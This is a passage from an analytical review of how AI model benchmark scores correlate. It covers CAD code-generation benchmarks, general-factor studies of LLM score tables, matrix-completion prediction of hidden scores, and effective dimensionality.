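Three of the nine models are Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Among the other six, which Li and colleagues call "frontier-scale", executability and solid overlap correlate at −0.27 instead of +0.50. Executability and judge score correlate at +0.30, and solid overlap and judge score at +0.64. From these six models alone, one might conclude that writing reliable code and matching a shape are unrelated, or even that they trade off.

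Range restriction explains part of the change. Suppose a sample keeps only a fraction u of the original standard deviation on one measure. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation changes from r to

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Leaving out the Qwen models reduces the standard deviation of solid overlap to 52% of its original value and that of executability to 89%. With r = 0.50 and u = 0.52, the range restriction formula gives a correlation of +0.29. Range restriction can therefore explain a drop from +0.50 to about +0.29, but not a negative correlation.

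The correlation is negative because of Kimi K3. Without that model, it is +0.85 for the remaining eight models and +0.49 for the remaining five frontier-scale ones, close to the +0.57 that the formula predicts.

*VisCAD* also reports results for the same nine models on 1,100 tasks from public benchmarks. Of these, 400 come from *P3D-Bench* (2026), which requires programs that are both visually plausible and geometrically precise. When scores are averaged over the five groups of public tasks with equal weight, executability and solid overlap correlate at +0.80 for the nine models and +0.57 for the six.

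| Executability and solid overlap | All models | Frontier-scale, predicted | Frontier-scale, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial parts | +0.50 | +0.29 | −0.27 |
| Industrial parts, without Kimi K3 | +0.85 | +0.57 | +0.49 |
| Public tasks | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.57 |

Kimi K3 stands out on the industrial parts mainly because of its results on written descriptions. Only 6% of its programs for those descriptions ran, so its average overlap of 0.458 comes from 33 of 568 designs. These 33 designs produce about three quarters of its overall lead over Gemini in solid overlap and all of its lead in surface overlap. On the other three kinds of input, its solid overlap is within 0.014 of Gemini's.

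Kimi K3 may be good at design but bad at writing FreeCAD code, or its code may have run mainly on easier descriptions. Its results on the public tasks suggest that the first explanation is partly right. On those tasks, its code ran 69% of the time, and it ranked third among the nine models on both solid overlap and judge score. But its lead on industrial parts, which makes the measures look separate, depends heavily on a few dozen designs.

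### Other CAD benchmarks

Sometimes one model leads on almost every score. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 106 designs with several components, such as chairs and tables. The benchmark checks whether the code runs, whether the solids are valid, whether the right components connect in the right way, and whether the design would serve its purpose. GPT-6 Astra had the best result on 12 of the 13 scores. The exception was clearance error, the average deviation in the gap between parts that fit together, which was 0.20 mm for MiniMax M2.7 and 0.33 mm for GPT-6 Astra. That score covers only joints that the software can find and measure, and MiniMax M2.7 produced few of those. It scored 2 out of 100 for getting the type of joint right, compared with 74 for GPT-6 Astra.

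Dong and colleagues stress that running code does not guarantee a correct assembly. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B's code ran on 50% of the designs but met the benchmark's overall standard, joint success, on only 1%. GLM-5.1's code ran on fewer designs, 31%, but met that standard on 15%. Across all 16 models, though, executability correlates at +0.72 (95% interval +0.36 to +0.90) with the share of running designs that a judge model considered functional. This share excludes programs that failed to run, so the correlation cannot result from counting failures as zero.

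*CADBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on reconstructing CAD programs from three-dimensional meshes or single images. CADFit, a specialised system that had the advantage of working from meshes, led on executability and on all three measures of precision. Among the seven systems that worked from images, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solid overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro the smallest Chamfer distance, and the specialised CAD-Coder the highest surface overlap and executability.

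Executability and solid overlap correlate at about +0.89 across the eleven systems, but part of that correlation comes from the scoring, because *CADBench* counts failed programs as zero overlap. Chamfer distance avoids this problem because it only covers programs that ran. It correlates with executability at −0.79 across the eleven systems and at −0.94 across the six general-purpose models. A smaller distance is better, so models that write working code more often also tend to produce more accurate shapes. CAD-Coder is an exception. Its code ran 95% of the time, more often than any general-purpose model's, but four of those six models had smaller distances.

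Doris and colleagues also correlated measures of precision across individual outputs. Solid and surface overlap had a Spearman correlation of only 0.57, and they recommend reporting both. This is sound advice for anyone inspecting a particular part, because a design can fill roughly the right volume but miss every groove. When averaged over many parts, however, solid and surface overlap correlate at +0.98 across the nine models in *RealCADBench*, so the models rank almost identically on both. The low correlation across individual outputs therefore doesn't show that some models are good at volumes and others at surfaces.

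*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest example of the original pattern, in which different models lead on different measures. Models received four views of an industrial part, such as a gear or a spring, and wrote a CadQuery program for it. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average overlap of the general-purpose models, 0.50, but its code ran on only 5.6% of the parts. That average must leave out failed programs, because counting them as zero would cap it at 0.056. GPT-4o's code ran on 87% of the parts, with an overlap of 0.19. Across the 12 general-purpose entries, some of them the same model with and without extended reasoning, execution rate and overlap correlate at −0.29, or +0.49 without o3.

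*BenchCAD* also measures how many of the operations essential to a part appear in the program, which comes closer to measuring design understanding. A spring, for example, calls for a sweep along a helix, and a twisted bracket calls for a twisting extrusion. CADEvolve, a small specialised model, had an overlap of 0.75, far above every general-purpose model. But it scored only 0.37 for essential operations, below every general-purpose entry with a score except two from Moonshot. It evidently approximated many shapes without building them the way an engineer would. For the 11 general-purpose entries that have both scores, overlap and essential operations correlate at just +0.24.

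In *VisCAD*, too, a specialised model ranks differently on different measures. Li and colleagues trained VisCAD-M1, a model with 27 billion parameters, to write FreeCAD programs from text, drawings, photographs and rendered images. On the public tasks, it had the highest average solid overlap of the ten models, at 0.390, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.375. Its average judge score ranked fifth, at 67.9, compared with 73.7 for GPT-5.5. The specialised systems in these benchmarks therefore differ from the general pattern in different ways. CAD-Coder runs more reliably than its precision would suggest, while CADEvolve and VisCAD-M1 match shapes better than expected from their other scores.

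These comparisons test different abilities, with no agreed definition of design understanding. A judge may reward a recognizable picture, *MUSE* checks how components connect, and *BenchCAD* checks for particular operations. *CADEngBench* (2026) adds tests of parameter changes, edits, and simulated motion and physics, because a program can produce the right shape once and fail when an engineer changes a dimension. A low correlation with one of these measures may not hold for the others.

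### Structure and motion in simulated machines

Outside CAD, *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to write programs that build working machines in Blender, a 3D graphics package. In the simplest task, the model sees a picture of a mechanism and must reproduce its structure and motion. A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores structure and motion separately from 0 to 10, and failed programs count as zero. The comparison covers seven models used directly, plus GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 as coding agents that can run and revise their programs.

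Peng and colleagues call the relation between the two scores asymmetric because models with good motion also have good structure, but good structure doesn't always bring equally good motion. Their example is Claude Fable 5.1 in direct use, which scored 4.04 for structure and 3.24 for motion after repairs to its code. However, every system scored 0.5 to 1.1 points lower on motion than on structure. A straight line fitted to the nine systems gives a motion score of 3.23 at Fable's structure score, so Fable fits the general relation almost exactly.

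Structure and motion scores correlate at +0.997 across the nine systems. Zeros for failed programs can't explain much of this correlation, because it is still +0.99 among the seven models in direct use when only programs that ran are counted. The asymmetry in this task is a difference in average scores, which isn't evidence that the two scores vary independently. Motion may be harder, or the judge may mark it more strictly.

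A task with longer chains of mechanisms gives better evidence of a one-way dependence, in which causal scores depend on structure. Each program has to simulate 4 to 13 stages in which, for example, a ball rolls down a ramp and tips a seesaw. Five models scored between 1.1 and 2.0 for structure but at most 0.15 for causality, which measures whether one stage triggers the next. The four systems with structure scores above 3 had causal scores from 1.8 to 5.3. No system had a high causal score without good structure, and a partly correct machine apparently isn't enough to keep the chain going. The two scores still correlate at +0.97. If one ability is necessary for another, a model's score on the first can be a very good predictor of its score on the second.

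Executability is a better candidate for a separate dimension. Fable's programs ran on the first try in 18% of the single-mechanism tasks and 91% of the longer chains. Peng and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra repair the failed programs of the seven models in direct use, and told it to fix technical errors without changing the intended design. On single mechanisms, the repairs raised Fable's executability from 18% to 100% and its structure score from 0.76 to 4.04.

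Those figures make it possible to estimate how good the crashed designs were. If the programs that already ran kept their scores, the average structure score of the repaired designs is the rise in the overall score divided by the rise in executability:

(4.04 − 0.76) / (1.00 − 0.18) = 4.0.

Fable's designs that ran without repair averaged 4.2, nearly the same as its repaired designs. For GPT-6 Astra, the two averages are 6.3 and 6.2. The averages differ by about half a point or less for six of the seven models. The exception is Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, but only 8% of its programs ran without repair, so its average for those designs is very uncertain.

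Among programs written by the same model, whether a program crashed was a poor predictor of how well it was designed. This is stronger evidence for treating executability and design as separate than a different model ranking first on each, although GPT-6 Astra may have improved some designs while repairing the programs. It also suggests that the programs that ran were not a particularly easy subset in this task.

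Across the seven models, initial executability correlates at +0.80 with the average structure score of designs that run after repair. Without GPT-6 Astra, the correlation falls to −0.06. The remaining six models are too few to tell whether the two abilities are independent or weakly related.

### Likelihood and sample quality

An older argument about image generators makes a stronger theoretical case for independence. Some image generators assign a probability density to every possible image. Researchers can grade these models by average log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the density a model gives to real images outside its training data. They can also check how realistic the model's own images look. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge showed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) that a model can do extremely well on either measure and badly on the other.

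Their main example, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre, starts with a good model p and a source of random noise q. The combined model draws from p 1% of the time and from q the other 99%, so its density for an image x is

m(x) = 0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x).

Nearly all of its samples are noise. But m(x) can never be less than 0.01p(x), so

ln m(x) ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100.

The combined model therefore loses at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (units of natural log-likelihood), on any image. This loss is negligible, since the scores of different models can differ by thousands of nats even for small images of 32 by 32 pixels. The limit stays the same for larger images, while log-likelihoods grow roughly in proportion to image size.

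The reverse is just as easy to construct. A model that reproduces stored training images with imperceptible noise generates convincing samples but assigns very low density to new images. If this model replaces the noise in the mixture, 99% of the samples look real and the log-likelihood again drops by at most 4.6 nats. Changing the 99% component can therefore turn useless samples into excellent ones while barely affecting the log-likelihood. Theis and colleagues conclude that log-likelihood and the appearance of samples are "largely independent".

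A mixture that generates mostly noise can still be adequate for classifying photographs, even though it would be useless for generating them. Suppose that each component can also classify images. The noise component assigns a real photograph such a low density that the good component almost entirely determines the classification.

*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) addresses this problem by measuring errors in individual samples, so a model whose output is 99% noise gets a correspondingly high error rate. In CAD, measuring executability similarly reveals failures that a score on successful outputs leaves out.

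The mixture argument shows that such models are possible, but not how common they are. Theis and colleagues mention a 2013 experiment by Gerhard and colleagues in which some models' log-likelihoods did correlate with how often their samples fooled people. They note that the images were small patches and that all the models were optimised for likelihood, and suggest that the correlation might disappear among models trained for other goals. The two results are compatible, because the mixture proves only that neither score guarantees the other, while the experiment found a correlation among models built in similar ways. Text2CAD is the same kind of counterexample for executability and precision.

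## Score tables covering many models and benchmarks

The CAD benchmarks graded the same outputs in several ways, usually for fewer than 20 models. Larger score tables combine separate benchmarks, from competition mathematics to web search, and cover dozens or hundreds of models. Nearly all of these benchmarks correlate positively, and one dimension accounts for most of the variation, even though independent abilities should be easier to see across such different tasks than in two measurements of the same CAD part. The evidence for a second dimension is weaker, and it is unclear what that dimension represents.

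### The first factor studies

Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023. Their three correlated factors together accounted for 82% of the variation in 27 tasks: 33% for comprehension, 31% for language modelling and 17% for reasoning. These shares seem to rule out a dominant dimension, but they come after a rotation, a step that redistributes the variation so that each task depends mainly on one factor. With an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, the first principal component of the same scores must hold at least

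(1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27 = 58%

of the variation.

Larger models scored higher on all three factors. The correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with better reasoning (+0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). This suggests the factors have partly separate causes, but the tuned and untuned models also differed in other ways, and one small tuned model had by far the lowest language modelling score.

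*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. They started with scores for 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face. Many of the models were slight variants of one another, so they removed near-copies in stages until 591 remained. They found a general factor and a smaller one that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. Looser filters, which kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

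Later papers cite different figures for how much of the variation this general factor explains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites 66%, while *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites 85%. The figures may come from different parts or versions of the analysis. Even the lower figure is above the 40 to 50% that Ilić and Gignac give for human intelligence tests.

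Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) related a few components of standard benchmark scores to training compute and used these components to predict performance on other tasks. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the second of these components emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming.

### Correlations in current score tables

Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other to check whether they rank models similarly only within a subject. The median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, compared with 0.73 overall. The gap would be much larger if each subject depended on a separate ability.

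Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. For such a pair, an observed correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval of about −0.43 to +0.98. The median correlation over more than a hundred pairs is much more reliable than the correlation for any one pair, but the pairs share models, so their errors don't fully cancel.

Epoch AI also warns that long time spans inflate the correlations. METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. The overall median correlation probably overstates how strongly benchmark scores correlate among current models.

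In Epoch AI's component analysis, the first component accounted for about half the variation. Twelve benchmarks make up 80% of it, with weights between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is close to a plain average. Epoch AI filled gaps in the table with scores from the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on the others, which may strengthen the pattern the analysis is meant to detect.

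*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark's loading, which is its correlation with the factor, was above 0.76. The square of a loading is the share of that benchmark's variation that the factor explains, so the factor explains at least 58% of the variation in each benchmark, leaving up to 42% unexplained.

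The first component's share depends partly on the number of tests, so average correlations are easier to compare across these studies. The last three averages in the table are based on the assumption that all the tests in a study correlate equally.

| Study | Models | Tests | Main dimension's share | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | At least 58% | 0.56 |
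| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (lower figure) | About 0.66 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | About 0.75 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | About 0.88 |

The first component in Epoch AI's analysis explains about half of the variance. For several dozen benchmarks on a common scale, that would correspond to an average correlation of just under 0.5. This is lower than Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73, perhaps because the component analysis included benchmarks with fewer models in common.

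A single factor that explains scores on popular benchmarks may not explain scores on unusual tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The combined score correlated at +0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but the score on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only +0.09. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that second correlation runs from −0.57 to +0.68, which is too wide to establish that the puzzles measure a separate ability.

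### Testing dimensions by hiding scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used prediction to test how many dimensions benchmark scores have. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23.3% of the table. The scores come from different testing setups, and many come from the models' own developers. The paper gives two figures for the developers' share, about half and about four fifths.

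Their method, matrix completion, uses the known scores to predict the missing ones. In the simplest version, each model has one number, a, for its strength, and each benchmark has one number, b, for how much its scores rise with strength. The predicted score is the benchmark's average plus a × b. A second factor adds another number for each model and each benchmark:

predicted score = benchmark average + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂.

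Suppose a benchmark has an average of 60, with b₁ = 10 and b₂ = 3. For a model with a₁ = 1.5 and a₂ = −2, the prediction is 60 + 15 − 6 = 69. With the first factor alone it would be 75.

To choose the number of factors, the analyst hides some of the known scores, fits the model to the rest, and compares its predictions with the hidden scores. Extra factors always improve the fit to the visible scores, but a factor that only fits noise makes the predictions worse. With this many gaps in the table, that happens after only a few factors. A model with r factors has r(84 + 133 − r) free numbers, which is 216 for one factor, 430 for two and 1,266 for six. If half of the known scores are hidden, only 1,302 remain to fit them.

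The error on hidden scores was lowest with two factors, both for raw scores and after a logit transformation, log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. The number of factors that predicts best may not equal the number of abilities, because a third ability could affect too few of the known scores for the method to estimate it.

The evidence for exactly two factors is also weaker than the evidence for a small number of factors. A model's hidden scores can be easy to predict if the table includes a closely related model, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the 17 newest models together and predicted each one's scores from older models and some of its own scores. Two factors still did best on transformed scores, but one, two and three factors did about equally well on raw scores. The best number of factors also depended on the method. A version that allows only non-negative numbers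 usually did best with one factor, and a probabilistic version did best with three or five. Both were less accurate than the method that did best with two.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also analysed parts of the table with no gaps. For 42 models on four benchmarks, the first component explained 90.4% of the variation and the first two explained 97.6%. For six models on 13 benchmarks, the shares were 89.6% and 95.9%. With six models there can be at most five components, and the first would explain roughly 40% on average if the scores were unrelated. The observed share is far higher, but six models provide little evidence about the second component, which adds only about six percentage points.

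### How accurate the predictions are

The final predictor, BenchPress, recovered hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 for a method that always predicts the benchmark's average. On an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. Some of the error is noise in the scores themselves. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that a different testing setup can change a score by more than 5.

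The BenchPress paper describes two numbers as largely determining a model's scores, but its method uses three for each model, two factors and an overall offset. The description is still roughly right, since a two-factor method without the offset had a median error of 5.1 points.

Another accuracy figure for BenchPress is misleading. BenchPress predicted scores for 27 newly released models using only data from older models and a few of each new model's own scores. The reported median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But this calculation counts every known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, 40% of the errors are automatically zero, and only about one in six of the real predictions has an error smaller than the reported median. The 4.6-point figure avoids this problem because it covers only hidden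 scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on each of 43 benchmarks after removing all other benchmarks in its category, and found no detectable change in prediction accuracy. Scores in other categories evidently contain much of the same information, as Epoch AI's correlations between categories also suggest.

They also report that 127 of 132 benchmarks have a correlation of at least 0.85 in absolute value with at least one other benchmark. This is less convincing, because each benchmark is compared with many others and some pairs share only five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks correlate this strongly about 7% of the time, so a benchmark compared with 100 unrelated ones in this way would correlate this strongly with about seven of them by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give a similar warning about a test of professional work and a test of web search, which correlate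 at 0.99 across five models.

### What the second dimension might measure

In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component separates tests of operating a computer and doing office work from tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models furthest toward the computer and office end are all Claude models, and the five furthest toward the other end are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini are both at the OpenAI end, so the component is not another measure of general strength. Epoch AI thinks it reflects Anthropic's focus on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

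The second component in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table partly resembles Epoch AI's, so the two may be related, but they don't seem to be the same dimension. Three of Epoch AI's five most "Claude-y" models are also in the top five on this component, and competition mathematics is at the opposite end of both. But tests of agents that search the web are at the mathematics end of this component, whereas agent tests are at the same end as Claude models in Epoch AI's.

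Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret their component as a difference between subjects, with long documents and coding at one end and web search and mathematics at the other. A single ability measured by tests of different difficulty could produce a similar result. Easy tests mainly separate weak models from average ones, while hard tests mainly separate average models from strong ones, so scores on an easy test plotted against scores on a hard test form a curve. A linear method needs a second component to describe that curve, and this component separates average models from both the weakest and the strongest.

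Their results look much like this. The five lowest models on the second component are four small ones and GPT-5.4, one of the strongest in the table. The top five, which include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, fall between these in strength. Older coding tests are at the same end as these average models, and two mathematics contests from 2026 are at the other end. The logit transformation reduces such curvature but may not remove it, so the second component could partly reflect difficulty.

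### Specialised abilities beneath the general one

Psychologists have debated a similar pattern for over a century. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a general intelligence, g, caused this. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it, and the pattern can exist without such a capacity.

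Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, which Krakauer cites, shows how. Suppose the mind has N small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random fraction p of them. Each test then uses pN abilities, and two tests have about p²N in common. If all the abilities matter equally, the expected correlation between the tests is

p²N / pN = p.

Tests that each use 70% of a set of separate abilities would correlate at about 0.7 even if there were no general ability. Language model benchmark scores could correlate for the same reason, because the tasks may share many separate skills.

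Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with complete results on five of them, the first component explained 90% of the variation. Some of that comes from general progress over time, since release date alone explained 47 to 72% of the variation in each benchmark. But much of the shared dimension remains among models of similar age. After Krakauer removed a linear time trend from each benchmark, the average correlation was still 0.71 and the first component explained 77% of the remaining variation.

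Krakauer argues that this general dimension hides specialised abilities that trade off against one another. He removed the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24.

The negative average isn't evidence of a trade-off, because the calculation makes it almost inevitable. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average. The five remainders for each model then add up to about zero, and if one is high, the others must be lower. For k remainders with equal variances and an average correlation r,

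k + k(k − 1)r = 0, so r = −1/(k − 1).

With five benchmarks, that average is −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. A table with one general ability and random noise would give the same average.

The leftover correlations varied widely around that average. MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) correlated at +0.59, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programs) at +0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, the first two pairs had the highest correlations, +0.86 and +0.90, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had the lowest, +0.47. This suggests two groups of related skills. But the groups still correlate positively, so a model that is better than expected for its date on one tends to be better on the other too.

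Krakauer's parallel analysis found no significant second component, but it couldn't have found one. The five components' variances must add up to 5, and the first was 4.50, so the other four shared about 0.50. The second needed more than 1.48 to count as significant. The test is good evidence that the first component is real, but it doesn't show whether a smaller second one exists.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in the first component's share, from 92% for seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for seven released in the following six months. He attributes this to developers specialising their models. The shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. For a single pair of benchmarks with seven models in each period, that difference is less than one standard error. Averaging over ten pairs makes the estimate more reliable, but all ten depend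 on the same 14 models. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, so some benchmarks had less room to distinguish between models. Specialisation is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it.

Krakauer also reports that the general component rotated by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added to the sample, and interprets this as a change in what general ability means. The cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the five benchmarks had almost the same weights before and after.

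### What a common dimension leaves open

A score table alone can't separate the possible causes of a common dimension, which include model size, training compute, release date and developers' efforts to improve everything at once. Size and date each correlate with the general pattern in the studies above, but larger and newer models usually also have better data and training methods. Krakauer adds that developers train models on overlapping text, build them to outperform earlier ones and often optimise them for known benchmarks.

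Nor does a dominant dimension mean that models of equal general strength perform equally well on a given task. Suppose a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and the general dimension accounts for 75% of the variation. The standard deviation of what remains is

20 × √0.25 = 10 points.

If these remainders are normally distributed, two models with the same general strength will typically differ by about 9.5 points. Even if the general dimension accounts for 90%, the typical difference is about 6 points. Some of each difference is noise, but the rest may matter to someone choosing a model for one kind of work.

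The predictions in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's study show the same limit. BenchPress put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of the time over all pairs without ties. These figures are medians over benchmarks, but treating them as percentages of all pairs would imply that BenchPress correctly ordered pairs less than five points apart only about 56% of the time, which is close to chance. It also identified only 72% of the models in the top tenth of a typical benchmark's ranking. Two or three numbers are enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but often not to pick the best model for a particular task.

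## Why the number of dimensions depends on the models and test items sampled

Estimates of the number of dimensions in Open LLM Leaderboard scores alone range from 1.7 to 5. Much of this range comes from differences in which models each analysis includes and whether it uses scores for whole benchmarks, subtasks or single questions. The formula for counting dimensions also matters, because some formulas count noise as ability.

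### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao applied one formula to 22 benchmarks. It starts from a pass/fail table with one row per task and one column per model, where 1 means that the model solved the task. The analyst centres the table by subtracting each task's average from its row. This removes differences in difficulty, and a task that every model solves becomes a row of zeros. Principal component analysis then divides the remaining variation among components. If σ² is the amount of variation in a component, the effective dimensionality (ED), which physicists know as the participation ratio, is

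ED = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴.

It equals 1 if one component holds all the variation, and K if K components hold equal amounts. Here is a small invented table:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After centring, every entry is +½ or −½, so each row contributes 4 × ¼ = 1 unit of variation. Tasks 1 to 3 share one pattern, and it has zero correlation with the pattern of task 4. The two components therefore hold 3 units and 1 unit, and

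ED = (3 + 1)² / (3² + 1²) = 1.6.

If the designer had written two tasks of each kind, ED would be 2. Both tables contain two unrelated patterns, but their EDs differ because ED depends on how many tasks draw on each ability as well as on the number of abilities.

When k scores all have the same variance, the formula reduces to

ED = k / (1 + (k − 1)q),

where q is the average squared correlation between pairs of scores. ED is therefore a summary of the correlations that ignores their signs. A strong trade-off lowers it as much as a strong positive relation does.

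The six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard have an ED of 1.7. MMLU-Pro, an exam with questions from 14 subjects, has an ED of 1.1 when each subject is treated as one score. The subject scores correlate at 0.95 on average, so a model's rank in biology is nearly the same as its rank in economics.

### Why single questions seem to have more dimensions

Analyzing the same exam question by question gives a very different result. Sha and Zhao found an ED of 6.8 across 12,257 MMLU-Pro questions and 47 models. In a second table, with 118 models and a similar number of questions, the ED was 20.8.

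Part of the increase comes from the size of the table. If results were completely random, ED for T tasks and N models would be about TN/(T + N), which is 47 for the first table and 117 for the second. The observed values are 15% and 18% of those figures, so the two tables are about equally far from random, and adding models raised ED without revealing much new structure.

Noise in pass/fail results also inflates the count. Suppose that 100 tasks have only one ability in common, that half the models solve each task, and that the underlying tendencies to solve any two tasks correlate at 0.5. If those tendencies follow a normal distribution, the pass/fail results correlate at only

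(2/π) arcsin 0.5 = 1/3,

and with a large number of models the ED is 100/(1 + 99/9) = 8.3, although the tasks share a single ability. The tetrachoric correction, which estimates the underlying correlation from pass/fail results, would bring it down to 3.9. The result is still not 1, because ED includes whatever is peculiar to each task. Averaging over hundreds of questions cancels most of that, which is why the subject scores look one-dimensional.

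Sha and Zhao simulated tables with 1 to 20 known abilities to check the bias. ED was too high by a factor of 1.5 to 8, and the errors were largest when there were few abilities, so they describe it as an upper bound. But ED can also be too low. On a benchmark of function calling, in which models operate software tools, ED was 1.5, but parallel analysis found three components. A small but real component barely raises ED, as when task 4 raised it only to 1.6.

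BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, had a raw ED of 29 over 153 models. Sha and Zhao compared its components with those of 100 shuffled tables and found that only eight were larger than expected by chance. They also split the models randomly into halves 50 times to see whether both halves gave the same components. Agreement was good for the first component (0.86), moderate for the second (0.69), and below 0.5 from the third onward. They conclude that eight or nine dimensions are statistically significant and two or three are reproducible, though their split-half results support two more strongly than three.

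A wider range of topics barely raised the number of dimensions. A hundred BigCodeBench tasks using one data-analysis library had an ED of about 18, and a hundred tasks using seven libraries had an ED of about 19. Sha and Zhao suggest that the variety comes from the tasks' logic. They found that visible features, such as shared libraries and difficulty, explain only 10.6% of the variation in correlations between tasks, and they attribute the remaining 89% to logical structure. But some of that remainder must be noise. With 153 models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, and the average correlation between tasks was only 0.13 in absolute value.

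The set of informative tasks also changes as models improve. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, ED fell by 28% as the average share of issues solved rose from 25% to 66%. The decline disappeared when Sha and Zhao looked only at the 70 tasks whose variance had stayed about the same. ED had apparently fallen because more tasks had become easy for nearly every system, not because the systems' abilities had merged.

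### A correlation that changes sign

The choice of models can also change the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks. In Sha and Zhao's 188-model subset, MATH and MuSR correlate at −0.64 instead of +0.5. The subset consists of all the models with public scores for each subtask, and it overrepresents well-known models. The 95% interval for the negative correlation runs from −0.71 to −0.54, so the small sample doesn't explain it. Six of the 15 pairs of benchmarks have clearly negative correlations in the subset, while all 15 are positive over the full 4,576 models.

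In their introduction, Sha and Zhao describe the reversal as a Simpson's paradox driven by model size. In a Simpson's paradox, a relation that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Here, models of similar size that score higher on MATH would tend to score lower on MuSR, and the positive correlation across all models would appear only because large models do better on both.

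| Models | Correlation between MATH and MuSR | After controlling for size |
|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | about +0.5 | +0.32 |
| Subset of 188 | −0.64 | −0.63 |

Sha and Zhao's own results contradict this explanation. Controlling for size weakens the correlation in the full leaderboard but leaves it positive, and hardly changes the correlation in the subset. Within the subset, the correlation is −0.68 for models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 for larger ones. In the full leaderboard, it is positive in all seven groups they checked, including groups of models of similar size.

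Something besides size must therefore matter, such as the selection or training style that Sha and Zhao also mention. For example, if well-known models of a given size tend to be either mathematics specialists or good general readers, the two scores will be negatively correlated among them. Comparing models of the same size and training type inside and outside the subset would help separate the explanations.

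### More dimensions among stronger models

People choosing a model usually compare only strong ones, which tend to differ along more dimensions than models in general. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) computed ED for three sets of benchmarks, first with all models and then with only the top half by average score. The last column shows how much of the increase in ED can be explained by range restriction.

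| Scores | All models | Top half | Top half, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 6 benchmarks | 1.88 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| Both versions of the leaderboard, 12 benchmarks | 2.11 | 4.80 | 4.5 |
| LiveBench, 7 scores | 2.63 | 4.74 | 5.2 |

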